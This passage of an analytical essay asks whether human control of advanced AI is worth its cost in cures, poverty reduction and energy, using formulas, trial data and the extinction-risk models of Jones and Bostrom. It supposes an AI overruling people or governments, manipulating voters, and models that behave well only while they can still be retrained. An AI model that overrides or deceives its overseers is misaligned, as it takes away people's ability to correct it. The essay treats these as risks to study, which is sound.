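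Davidson also compares AI with a person or small group that has seized power, not with elected governments that courts and rival parties can restrain. If he is right, the lesson could be to prevent takeovers by both AI and people.

A small change to the earlier formula shows when giving up control would make sense. As before, let a be the chance that a system's aims match ours, and c the chance that people could correct it if they didn't. Now let m be the chance that whoever controls an aligned system misuses it, so that most people never get the benefits. Then the chance of a good outcome is

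with human control: a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × c

without human control: a

Control is better when (1 − a) × c is greater than a × m. If a is 70% and c is 50%, control is better only if m, the chance of misuse, is below about 21%. If a is 99% and c is still 50%, m must be below about 0.5%. So the more certain people are that a system is aligned, the weaker the case for controlling it, and the more it matters who would be in control.

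### Reasons to keep the power to correct

One reply is that nobody can yet show that a is close to 99%. Altman himself says no lab has solved alignment. The good behavior of current models is weak evidence that a is high, because developers can still retrain or replace these models, which might behave very differently if developers could not.

A second reply is that people can give up control later, but might never be able to take it back. If they keep control and ten years of testing show that a system is trustworthy, they can let it act freely then. During those ten years, they would lose the extra good it could have done by overruling them. They would still lose less than if they did without the system, since it could design drugs under supervision.

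The power to correct an AI system would be useful even if developers gave it exactly the aims people have today, because people change their minds about what is right. A powerful AI built in 1800 to serve the values of governments at the time might have protected slavery. Developers could design a system to keep learning from people as their views change, but somebody would still need to be able to correct it if it learned the wrong lesson.

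Human control can also become permanent, which is a problem for both replies. Dictators can lose power because they grow old or their generals turn against them. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers would not need generals, and good enough medicine might stop the ruler from aging. The chance to fix mistakes is therefore a reason to keep control among many people who can remove one another from power, but a much weaker reason to give it to a single company or president.

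### Decisions that people may want to make themselves

Some people would object to letting AI make decisions even if it made better ones than humans. Pope Leo XIV took this view when he met AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quotes him as saying, "Machines are tools, not persons." He argued that AI systems do not know from within what love, work or responsibility mean, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human oversight.

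Part of his case is practical. He warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity", with no human to hold responsible. A very reliable AI with a good complaints procedure might meet that objection, but not the objection that such decisions belong to people. In his May 2026 encyclical (Universitas, *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*), Leo says that aligning AI with human values is not enough unless people can also openly discuss which ethical frameworks it follows.

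This view doesn't depend on religion. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain, preferred self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity. Proof that the British could run hospitals better would presumably not have changed his mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the good treatment depends on the master's will. People living under an AI they could not stop would be in a similar position, even if it always treated them well.

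The value of self-government is harder to judge. Someone dying of cancer might gladly let an AI run the health service if it would save her, and a healthy person who wants humans to keep making the decisions is asking her to make a sacrifice. Still, few people would need to give up all control. They could let AI choose treatments and plan the power supply, but keep making their own decisions about war, punishment and what AI is for.

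If people want to govern themselves, an aligned AI might let them without being forced to. In daily life, this could look the same as human control. The difference would appear only if the AI came to believe that people were about to make a terrible mistake, because they could then go ahead only if the AI let them.

### Whose control, and required for what

The arguments about power show that "control" is too vague a word for what the goals require, not that the goals can be met without control. A dictator who used AI to let half the population starve would still have control of it by the usual definition. For the benefits to reach everyone, the people meant to benefit need some power over those who give AI its instructions, through votes, courts, rival suppliers or ownership. Pope Leo made a similar point at the Vatican, saying that the principles for AI are already known and that the most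 urgent need is for institutions to put them into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*.

If an aligned AI could end disease with nobody controlling it, then control is not strictly required. But until people can check whether a system is aligned, keeping the power to correct it raises the chance of success, provided the people who hold that power are not too likely to misuse it. Control is then required in the sense that people should insist on it for now, and better tests of alignment could remove that requirement.

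Better tests would not change the minds of people who think human decisions matter in themselves. They want control whether or not it helps end disease, poverty or energy scarcity. Control is therefore a fourth goal for them, and they may have to accept slower progress on the other three to keep it.

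## Whether the three goals depend on advanced AI

For people who want control of advanced AI only as a means to the three goals, its importance depends on how much those goals require advanced AI. "Advanced" here means AGI or superintelligence. AI systems that read X-rays or predict protein shapes raise few control problems, so this section counts their contributions as progress without advanced AI. If governments can end extreme poverty with tools they already have, they can do it before anyone learns to control a superintelligence, though they would still have to stop an uncontrolled one from undoing the gain.

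### What medicine has done without AI

Smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease. Vaccinators had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that took little training to use. When they found a case, they vaccinated everyone around the patient. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

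Health workers have nearly eradicated Guinea worm, a parasite that people swallow in dirty water. They did this without a vaccine or a drug, by teaching villagers to strain their water through cloth and keeping infected people out of ponds. Cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024.

Many people still die of diseases that doctors know how to prevent or cure. The WHO estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024 and tuberculosis killed 1.23 million, although a course of antibiotics cures most tuberculosis patients. As with HIV drugs, the main problem is getting treatment to people. Better science could still make delivery easier. Amodei points out that patients need malaria treatment each time they catch the disease, so a single-dose vaccine would be much simpler to distribute.

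Heart disease, cancer, diabetes and other non-infectious diseases killed at least 43 million people in 2021, about three quarters of all deaths unrelated to the pandemic, according to the WHO. Doctors can prevent or postpone many of these deaths, but they can't cure Alzheimer's disease or most cancers that have spread, or halt ageing. The case that ending disease requires advanced AI is therefore mostly about these conditions.

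### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei made the best-known forecast of what AI could do about disease, extreme poverty and energy scarcity. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He expects that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biologists will make progress that would otherwise have taken 50 to 100 years.

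Amodei thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that millions of AI biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

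He doesn't think intelligence can do everything, and he lists five things that limit it:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Researchers may lack data that no amount of thinking can replace.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

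Because of the first limit, he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

Amodei forecasts when diseases would end, and largely concedes that people could end them without AI, because he measures progress by what human biologists would have achieved anyway. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he says puts people on pace to eliminate most cancer this century. At a steady 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 78% in 75 years, and the 95% reduction he thinks AI makes possible would take almost 150 years. So people may not need advanced AI to end most cancer eventually, but nearly everyone who has cancer now or will get it in the next few decades could need it.

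### The years spent on trials

Drug testing is the most obvious obstacle to this timetable. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful ones took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval. Only 7.9% of drugs that entered human trials were approved. Phase 2, when researchers first test whether a drug works in patients, had the highest failure rate, at 71%.

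Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge trial to detect the benefit. Statistics supports this point, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works four times as well can be tested on about a sixteenth as many patients. He expects excellent drugs to get through testing in about a year, and points out that regulators authorised COVID vaccines in nine months.

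COVID was unusually well suited to a quick trial, though. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine or a placebo to more than 43,000 people in the middle of a pandemic, and within months 170 of them had caught the virus, enough to show the vaccine worked. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease might work as well, but researchers would still have to wait years to see who became ill. Amodei accepts that ageing poses this problem in an extreme form. He hopes scientists will find measurements that show early whether a treatment is working.

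### An AI-discovered drug in patients

Rentosertib shows how much of this process AI has shortened so far. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets, which nobody had linked to the disease, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the protein to choosing a compound for further testing.

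*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) then tested the drug in 71 patients, mainly to assess its safety. The researchers randomly assigned 54 patients to one of three dosing schedules and 17 to a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which. In the three drug groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one side effect or other medical problem, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

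A secondary result was more exciting. Patients on the highest dose could blow out 98 millilitres more air after a full breath than at the start, while patients on the placebo could blow out 20 millilitres less. This matters because existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it.

However, the highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for their improvement ran from 11 to 186 millilitres. The researchers also tracked many outcomes at three doses, so one good result could be partly luck. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the data on quality of life as "largely inconclusive".

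Promising early results can disappear in a larger trial. Pamufetinib, another recent drug, for a related group of scarring lung diseases, seemed to delay the disease in a small early study, but in a larger trial patients on the 100-milligram dose ended up with less lung capacity than the comparison group (HCPLive, 2026). Rentosertib has better evidence than pamufetinib did at the same stage, because the early pamufetinib study had no comparison group. Even so, the trial by Xu and colleagues is only weak evidence that rentosertib works, though it is good evidence that AI can help find a drug worth testing.

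Doctors gave rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial in September 2026. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Human testing began around the end of 2021, so testing and approval would take eight or nine years. AI shortened the 18-month stage but has done much less to shorten the others. Half of the patients diagnosed when phase 3 began will probably die before the drug is approved, even if it works.

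AI could also help by choosing drugs that fail less often. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, compared with about half of drugs generally. Only ten had reached phase 2, and about 40% of those had passed. If these rates held, and AI-discovered drugs did as well as others in the later stages, about 18% would reach patients, more than double the usual rate.

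### AI in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of a much more limited AI system offers stronger evidence that AI can help patients. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast cancer screening to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

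Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group were 12% less likely to be diagnosed with cancer between screenings, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

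The researchers did not measure whether fewer women died, and finding more cancers can mean treating some that would never have caused harm. But the trial was large and randomised, and saving radiologists' time is valuable in itself because many countries don't have enough radiologists. The AI system could only score mammograms, so people got these benefits without anyone first having to work out how to control a superintelligence.

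### Extreme poverty

The World Bank estimates that a little over 800 million people, about one in ten, were living on less than $3.00 a day in 2025, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990. AI contributed almost nothing to this decline. Most of it came from economic growth in Asia, above all in China, where farmers gained the right to sell their crops and hundreds of millions of people moved into factory and city work.

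That progress may be about to stop. Max Roser of Our World in Data, drawing on World Bank projections, expects the number of extremely poor people to fall slightly by 2030 and then start rising. Most people who are still extremely poor live in countries whose economies have barely grown for decades, and many of these countries are at war or have weak governments. The World Bank expects nearly 60% of extremely poor people to live in conflict-affected or unstable countries by 2030.

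Cash transfers could nearly end extreme poverty without waiting for economic growth. In *What would it cost to end extreme poverty?* (2025), Roshni Sahoo and colleagues used household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate the cost of cutting the poverty rate to 1%. They used the previous official poverty line of $2.15 a day and assumed that governments can't see people's incomes and have to guess them from things like household size or roof material. They estimated a cost of $170 billion a year for those countries, and about 0.3% of world output for the whole world if the same approach worked everywhere.

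World output is roughly $110 trillion, so 0.3% is about $330 billion a year. That is more than five times what it would cost if officials knew exactly how much each person lacked, because some money goes to people who don't need it and some people get more than they need. It is also more than the $212 billion rich countries gave in official aid for all purposes in 2024. The newer, higher poverty line would raise the cost further. The world can clearly afford it, so the obstacle is political. Voters in rich countries would have to agree to pay every year, and governments in poor countries, including some at war, would have to let the money reach the people who need it.

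AI has made this kind of programme somewhat better. When Togo wanted to send cash to poor people during the COVID pandemic, it had no reliable list of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records, such as how often people made calls. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), they estimate that this reduced the number of poor people wrongly left out by 4–21%, compared with the government's options for choosing recipients by where they lived. The model helped officials find poor people but didn't change how much money there was to give them.

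Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because an economy "involves a lot of constraints from humans". In his dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from AI-guided economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where annual output per person is about $2,000, up to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Even ten years is optimistic, because the region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year. Ten years of 20% growth would make the economy 6.2 times larger, which would be about enough if the population stayed the same. With population growth, catching up would take about 12 years.

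No large country has sustained growth of 20% a year. The East Asian economies Amodei uses for comparison grew by about 10%. He also warns that automation could make development harder for countries that haven't industrialised yet. Poor countries have often grown by making clothes and electronics cheaply for export, and that will no longer work if robots elsewhere can make the same goods for less. Advanced AI could therefore help to end extreme poverty or make it harder to end, depending on who owns the machines and what governments do.

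### Energy

Measured by access to electricity, energy scarcity affects about as many people as extreme poverty does. *Tracking SDG 7* (2025), a report by five international organisations including the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the WHO, counts 666 million people without electricity in 2023, 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. About 2.1 billion people cooked with wood, charcoal or other polluting fuels.

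These homes lack electricity mainly because it is hard to pay for wires, solar panels and repairs in places where customers can afford very little power. Masami Kojima and Chris Trimble of the World Bank found in 2016 that electricity companies in only two of 39 African countries took in enough money to cover their costs, and a company that loses money on every customer has little reason to connect more. A global shortage of electricity is not the cause. If each of the 666 million people used 200 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for lights, phones, a fan and a television, they would need about 133 terawatt-hours. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025).

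Countries have brought electricity to people who lacked it using ordinary technology and public money. In India, about half a billion people gained access to electricity between 2000 and the late 2010s. The IEA estimated in 2022 that bringing electricity and clean cooking to everyone in Africa by 2030 would take about $25 billion a year.

Energy has also become much cheaper without advanced AI. The International Renewable Energy Agency reports that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from 41.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024. The cost of large battery systems fell by 93% over the same period. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere created a market, and manufacturers, mostly in China, learned to make panels and batteries more cheaply as they made more of them. In many places, the main obstacles to solar power are now waiting lists for grid connections,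 planning rules and the cost of supplying power through long dark winters.

Meanwhile, AI is adding to electricity demand. The IEA expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the 2024 figure and just under 3% of the world's electricity, with AI as the main reason for the growth. That share is small, but data centres cluster together, so they can strain local grids and raise electricity prices for people nearby.

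AI may offset some of that electricity use by improving energy technology. Google and DeepMind said in 2019 that machine-learning forecasts had made the output of Google's wind farms about 20% more valuable, because the company could promise power to the grid a day ahead.

Fusion, which releases energy by joining atomic nuclei, is a more ambitious use of AI. Many reactor designs hold a gas hotter than the sun inside a ring of magnets, and the gas becomes unstable within thousandths of a second. Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained an AI system in a simulator and then let it control all 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss research reactor (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The system held the gas in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a similar method at a reactor in San Diego to predict one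 kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the gas away from it.

Both experiments solved real problems in fusion engineering, but neither produced useful power, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. Engineers must also find materials that survive years of neutron bombardment and then build plants cheaply enough to compete with solar power. AI might help with the materials, but even if a superintelligence designed a perfect reactor, people or machines would still have to build thousands of them.

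### Why institutions may set the pace

In tuberculosis care, cash transfers and African power lines, people know what to do, but somebody has to pay for it, allow it or organise it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI in general will face the same kind of obstacle. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast the technology improves.

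Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people say superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease. Others answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds drugs, and leave it there. Kapoor and colleagues start from the second answer and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. The FDA's faster reviews after it received extra funding in 1992 support this approach, since they saved lives without AI.

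In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, building products from it and getting people to use them are separate steps that happen at different speeds. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right on both points, the three goals depend mainly on reforming institutions, and proving that superintelligence is controllable is much less urgent.

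Some evidence suggests that the main bottleneck in research is already moving. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of these scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said they had a bigger backlog of untested ideas.

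Checking the AI's work uses up some of the time the AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. In biology, checking a prediction about a protein often means running the experiment that the prediction was meant to replace.

These findings have limits. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract people who use AI heavily, and it relied on their own estimates. Many of the researchers who ran the study work for Google, which sells AI. A backlog is also a loss only if the ideas are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't measure their quality, though he suspects many are worth testing. About half of the scientists said AI nudged them towards safer projects, which would be a poor way to find the rare discoveries that Amodei thinks drive biology.

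Still, the direction of the finding is plausible, and people who build AI report the same thing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest new question for policymakers and science funders is how to check a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### Could superintelligence remove the bottlenecks?

The survey covers only AI that helps human scientists. Amodei replies that a far more capable AI would run the whole research process, so it could also work on the bottlenecks. He expects slow experiments, missing data and human rules to hold this AI back at first, but he expects it to find ways around them over time.

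Choosing better experiments is the easiest way to do this. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once scientific reasoning is plentiful, the central problem becomes deciding what to test, and that the choice should reflect how plausible the idea is, what the test costs and how much it would reduce uncertainty. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that where physical experiments slow research, AI can help design a better next experiment by comparing past results with competing theories on a scale no person could manage.

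About 8 in 100 drugs that enter human trials now reach patients. If AI could predict failures well enough to raise that to 50, the same number of trials would deliver more than six times as many new drugs, even if each drug still took eight years. Slow trials therefore don't refute Amodei's forecast. They delay the first results, but they don't limit how many diseases researchers can work on at once, provided there are enough patients, doctors and money for all the trials.

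Researchers could also replace slow experiments with fast ones, using simulations or lab-grown tissue that behaves like a human body. But somebody has to collect the data needed to make a simulation accurate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that most of the experiments researchers can automate are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Codreanu expects clinical testing to keep requiring people in the short and medium term. Neither gives a reason why these limits must be permanent, and AI has passed many limits that people confidently predicted for it. Nobody yet knows how accurate a simulated patient could become.

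Superintelligence seems less able to remove political bottlenecks, at least by acceptable means. It could make cash transfers cheaper to run or design better power grids, but governments would still have to agree to pay for them. An AI system could overrule an unwilling government or manipulate its voters, but then the government or voters would have lost control. Amodei rules this out for an aligned AI, and doesn't think governments should hand over their economic policy. So forecasts that rely more on AI getting past human institutions also rely more on people giving up power they may not be able to get back.

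### Which goals depend on it most

Ending disease depends on advanced AI the most, ending energy scarcity less, and ending extreme poverty the least. But each goal has easier and harder versions, and the differences within a goal can be larger than those between goals.

| Version of the goal | What could achieve it without advanced AI | Main obstacle | Dependence on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
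| Electricity in every home | Grids, solar panels and batteries | Poor customers and loss-making suppliers | Very low |
| Everyone above $3.00 a day | Economic growth and cash transfers | Politics and war | Low |
| Cheap and plentiful energy | More solar, wind, storage and nuclear power | Speed of construction | Low to moderate |
| Very few deaths from infections | Existing drugs and vaccines, plus some new ones | Delivery | Low to moderate |
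| Cures for most cancer and dementia | Decades more of ordinary research | Missing knowledge and slow trials | High for people alive today |
| Halting ageing | Nothing known | Missing knowledge | Highest |

The lower rows are less certain because they depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Limited AI systems might make those discoveries, in which case even the last two goals would not need AGI. The top two rows could also change. If growth in the poorest countries stays as weak as Roser expects and rich countries keep refusing to pay, wealth from advanced AI might be the most realistic way to end extreme poverty, even though cheaper ways have existed for years.

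The last two rows are the only ones for which there is a good argument that people will have to wait a long time without advanced AI. These rows also cover many of the people with the most to lose from waiting, since someone with dementia today can't benefit from a cure in 2080. People without electricity could get a power line next year without taking any risk with superintelligence.

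## How much risk the benefits could justify

For someone with dementia today, the choice may be between advanced AI and no cure at all. If building that AI might also kill everyone, the question is how large a chance of extinction the cure is worth. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each tried to calculate this. The highest acceptable risk in their models ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on the assumptions.

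Both calculate an acceptable risk of extinction, which is different from an acceptable risk of losing control because people could lose control of AI and survive. If half of all losses of control killed everyone and the other half left people living much as they do now, the acceptable chance of losing control would be twice the acceptable chance of extinction. If some losses led to lives worse than death, the acceptable chance of losing control would be lower.

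### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. He asks how long society should keep using the AI if it can stop at any time and keep the wealth it has gained.

Each extra year makes everyone 10% richer but puts everyone's life at risk, so weighing the two requires valuing life and wealth in the same terms. By a typical American estimate, a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years they might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

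Let v be the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. Using the AI for another year gains g and loses δ × v, so society should stop when

v = g/δ.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that happens when v, which starts at 6, reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and being alive to enjoy them matters more.

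The speed of that rise depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists often assume log utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Then v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. v reaches 10 when the logarithm reaches 4, which means people are about 55 times richer than today. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%, so society accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

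If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should never start. The answer changes from "carry on for 40 years" to "never" at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and nobody can measure such a risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below 1.7%. The model therefore can't settle whether to build the AI, but it does show which assumptions matter most.

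One of those assumptions is that the person deciding has an average American income. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. Under his log formula, v is below 5 for anyone who consumes less than about $14,700 a year, which includes most of the world's population. Even at a 2% yearly risk, someone living on $3.00 a day would want to run the AI for 26 years, which means accepting a 40% chance of extinction. But cash transfers could lift most of these people out of extreme poverty without endangering anyone, so the gamble looks reasonable to them only if richer people refuse to help.

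### Why longer lives justify more risk than wealth

Log utility may exaggerate how much people would gain from enormous wealth. Jones also tries utility functions in which extra consumption loses its value faster. In one of them, well-being equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to that of an average American today. That person's well-being is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and doubling it again adds only another 0.25. Well-being can't exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth from today's level. With this function and a 1% yearly risk, society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%.

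A second model in the paper replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. Jones adds up well-being over all future years, giving less weight to later ones. He assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI and that 1% of people die each year. With the same utility function, the total is 325 units without AI and about 342 with AI and 10% growth. The future with AI is only about 5% better, so adopting it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4.9%. With a utility function in which extra consumption loses value even faster, the limit is 1.9%.

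If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 years to 200, the total rises to about 458, and society should accept a risk of up to 29%. The model doesn't treat a second century of life like a tenth car, which adds much less to a person's life than the first. Jones describes avoiding an ordinary death and avoiding extinction as being "in the same units" because both give a person more years alive.

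| How fast extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

These limits come from the 2023 working paper, which an economics journal published as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024. The lower two rows suggest that a cure for ageing could justify a substantial risk, but making comfortable people richer could not. Of the three goals, ending disease is therefore the strongest reason to accept such a risk, and it also depends most on advanced AI.

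Two simplifications make the limits higher than many people would accept. The model compares only adopting the AI now and never adopting it, though Jones says it may be best to wait while researchers reduce the risk. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction would be much worse, and including that view in the model would lower the limits.

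### Paying to reduce the risk

Society could also build the AI and pay to make it safer. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much this would be worth. Jones compares it with the COVID pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5% of output a year. But this assumes the spending would remove all of the risk, some of which may be impossible to remove at any price.

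Jones therefore multiplies three numbers to test whether spending anything is worthwhile:

- The share of the removable risk that a full year's output would eliminate, which he sets at half.
- The number of years before the danger arrives, which he sets at ten.
- The value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of output. If half of a 1% risk is removable and the rest of a person's life is worth 120 years of output, this is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6.

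The product is 3, and some spending is worthwhile whenever it is above 1. With these numbers, the full model gives 15.8% of output a year as the best amount to spend. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

He then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year.

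The calculation uses random values because the real ones are unknown, so the 65% is not the probability that such spending would work. No one knows whether $300 billion a year would make AI much safer. But the calculation assumes a fairly low risk and counts only people alive today, so readers can accept it without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism or caring about distant generations. Spending money on safety also needn't delay cures, unless it takes scientists or computers away from developing them.

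### The patient and the surgeon

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a comparison to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. He might live several more months without an operation, while surgery could kill him immediately or give him many more years.

Bostrom's simplest model asks whether launching superintelligence immediately would raise people's average remaining life expectancy, which is now about 40 years. If it succeeded, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

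(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33%. The extraordinary 97% therefore depends on the assumption that superintelligence would halt ageing and not just cure some diseases.

This limit is the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, and it would be a strange guide to action. At a 96% risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but everyone would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom himself says few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

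The limit is also based on the assumption that extinction is the worst possible outcome. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that people might instead end up in permanent servitude. If every failure led to 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the limit would fall to 49%.

Yudkowsky and Soares could use this model and still refuse to launch. At a 99% risk, life expectancy would fall to 14 years. If safety research made no progress, never launching would be the best choice under the model.

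### When waiting stops being worthwhile

A patient might also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom models this by letting safety research reduce the risk while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year. With a life expectancy of 40 years, 2.5% of people in the model die each year.

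Waiting for the first year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. Meanwhile, 2.5% of people die, but only half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting loses about 1.25 points. The delay is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and more of the people who die while waiting would have survived. The gain and the loss balance when the risk equals

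(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Subtracting m₁ allows for the extra year of life that survivors get from waiting.

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and r = 10%, the formula gives 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. The risk takes about 9.5 years to fall from 50% to 19%. The paper's table lists 9.4 years because it is calculated with the risk falling by exactly 10% each year. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, although about a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

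In the model, the starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how low the risk must fall before they launch. If it started at 80%, they would wait about 14 years and launch at the same 19%. If it started at 5%, they would launch immediately. The speed of research does change the threshold. If research halved the risk every year, people should wait about four years, until it was down to roughly 3%. If research reduced it by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, even at a 50% risk, because they would gain so little by waiting.

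Other assumptions change the wait by a few years. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress, discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Also assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good shortens it to 6.7. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4.

The constant death rate of 2.5% a year is a more serious problem because, although it gives the right average lifespan, it puts far too many deaths in the near future. Only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, though the rate for people alive today will rise as they age. If it reached 1% by the time of the launch, the same formula would give a wait of about 18 years, until the risk had fallen to 8%. So the launch in the paper's example comes much too early, even if people care only about those alive today.

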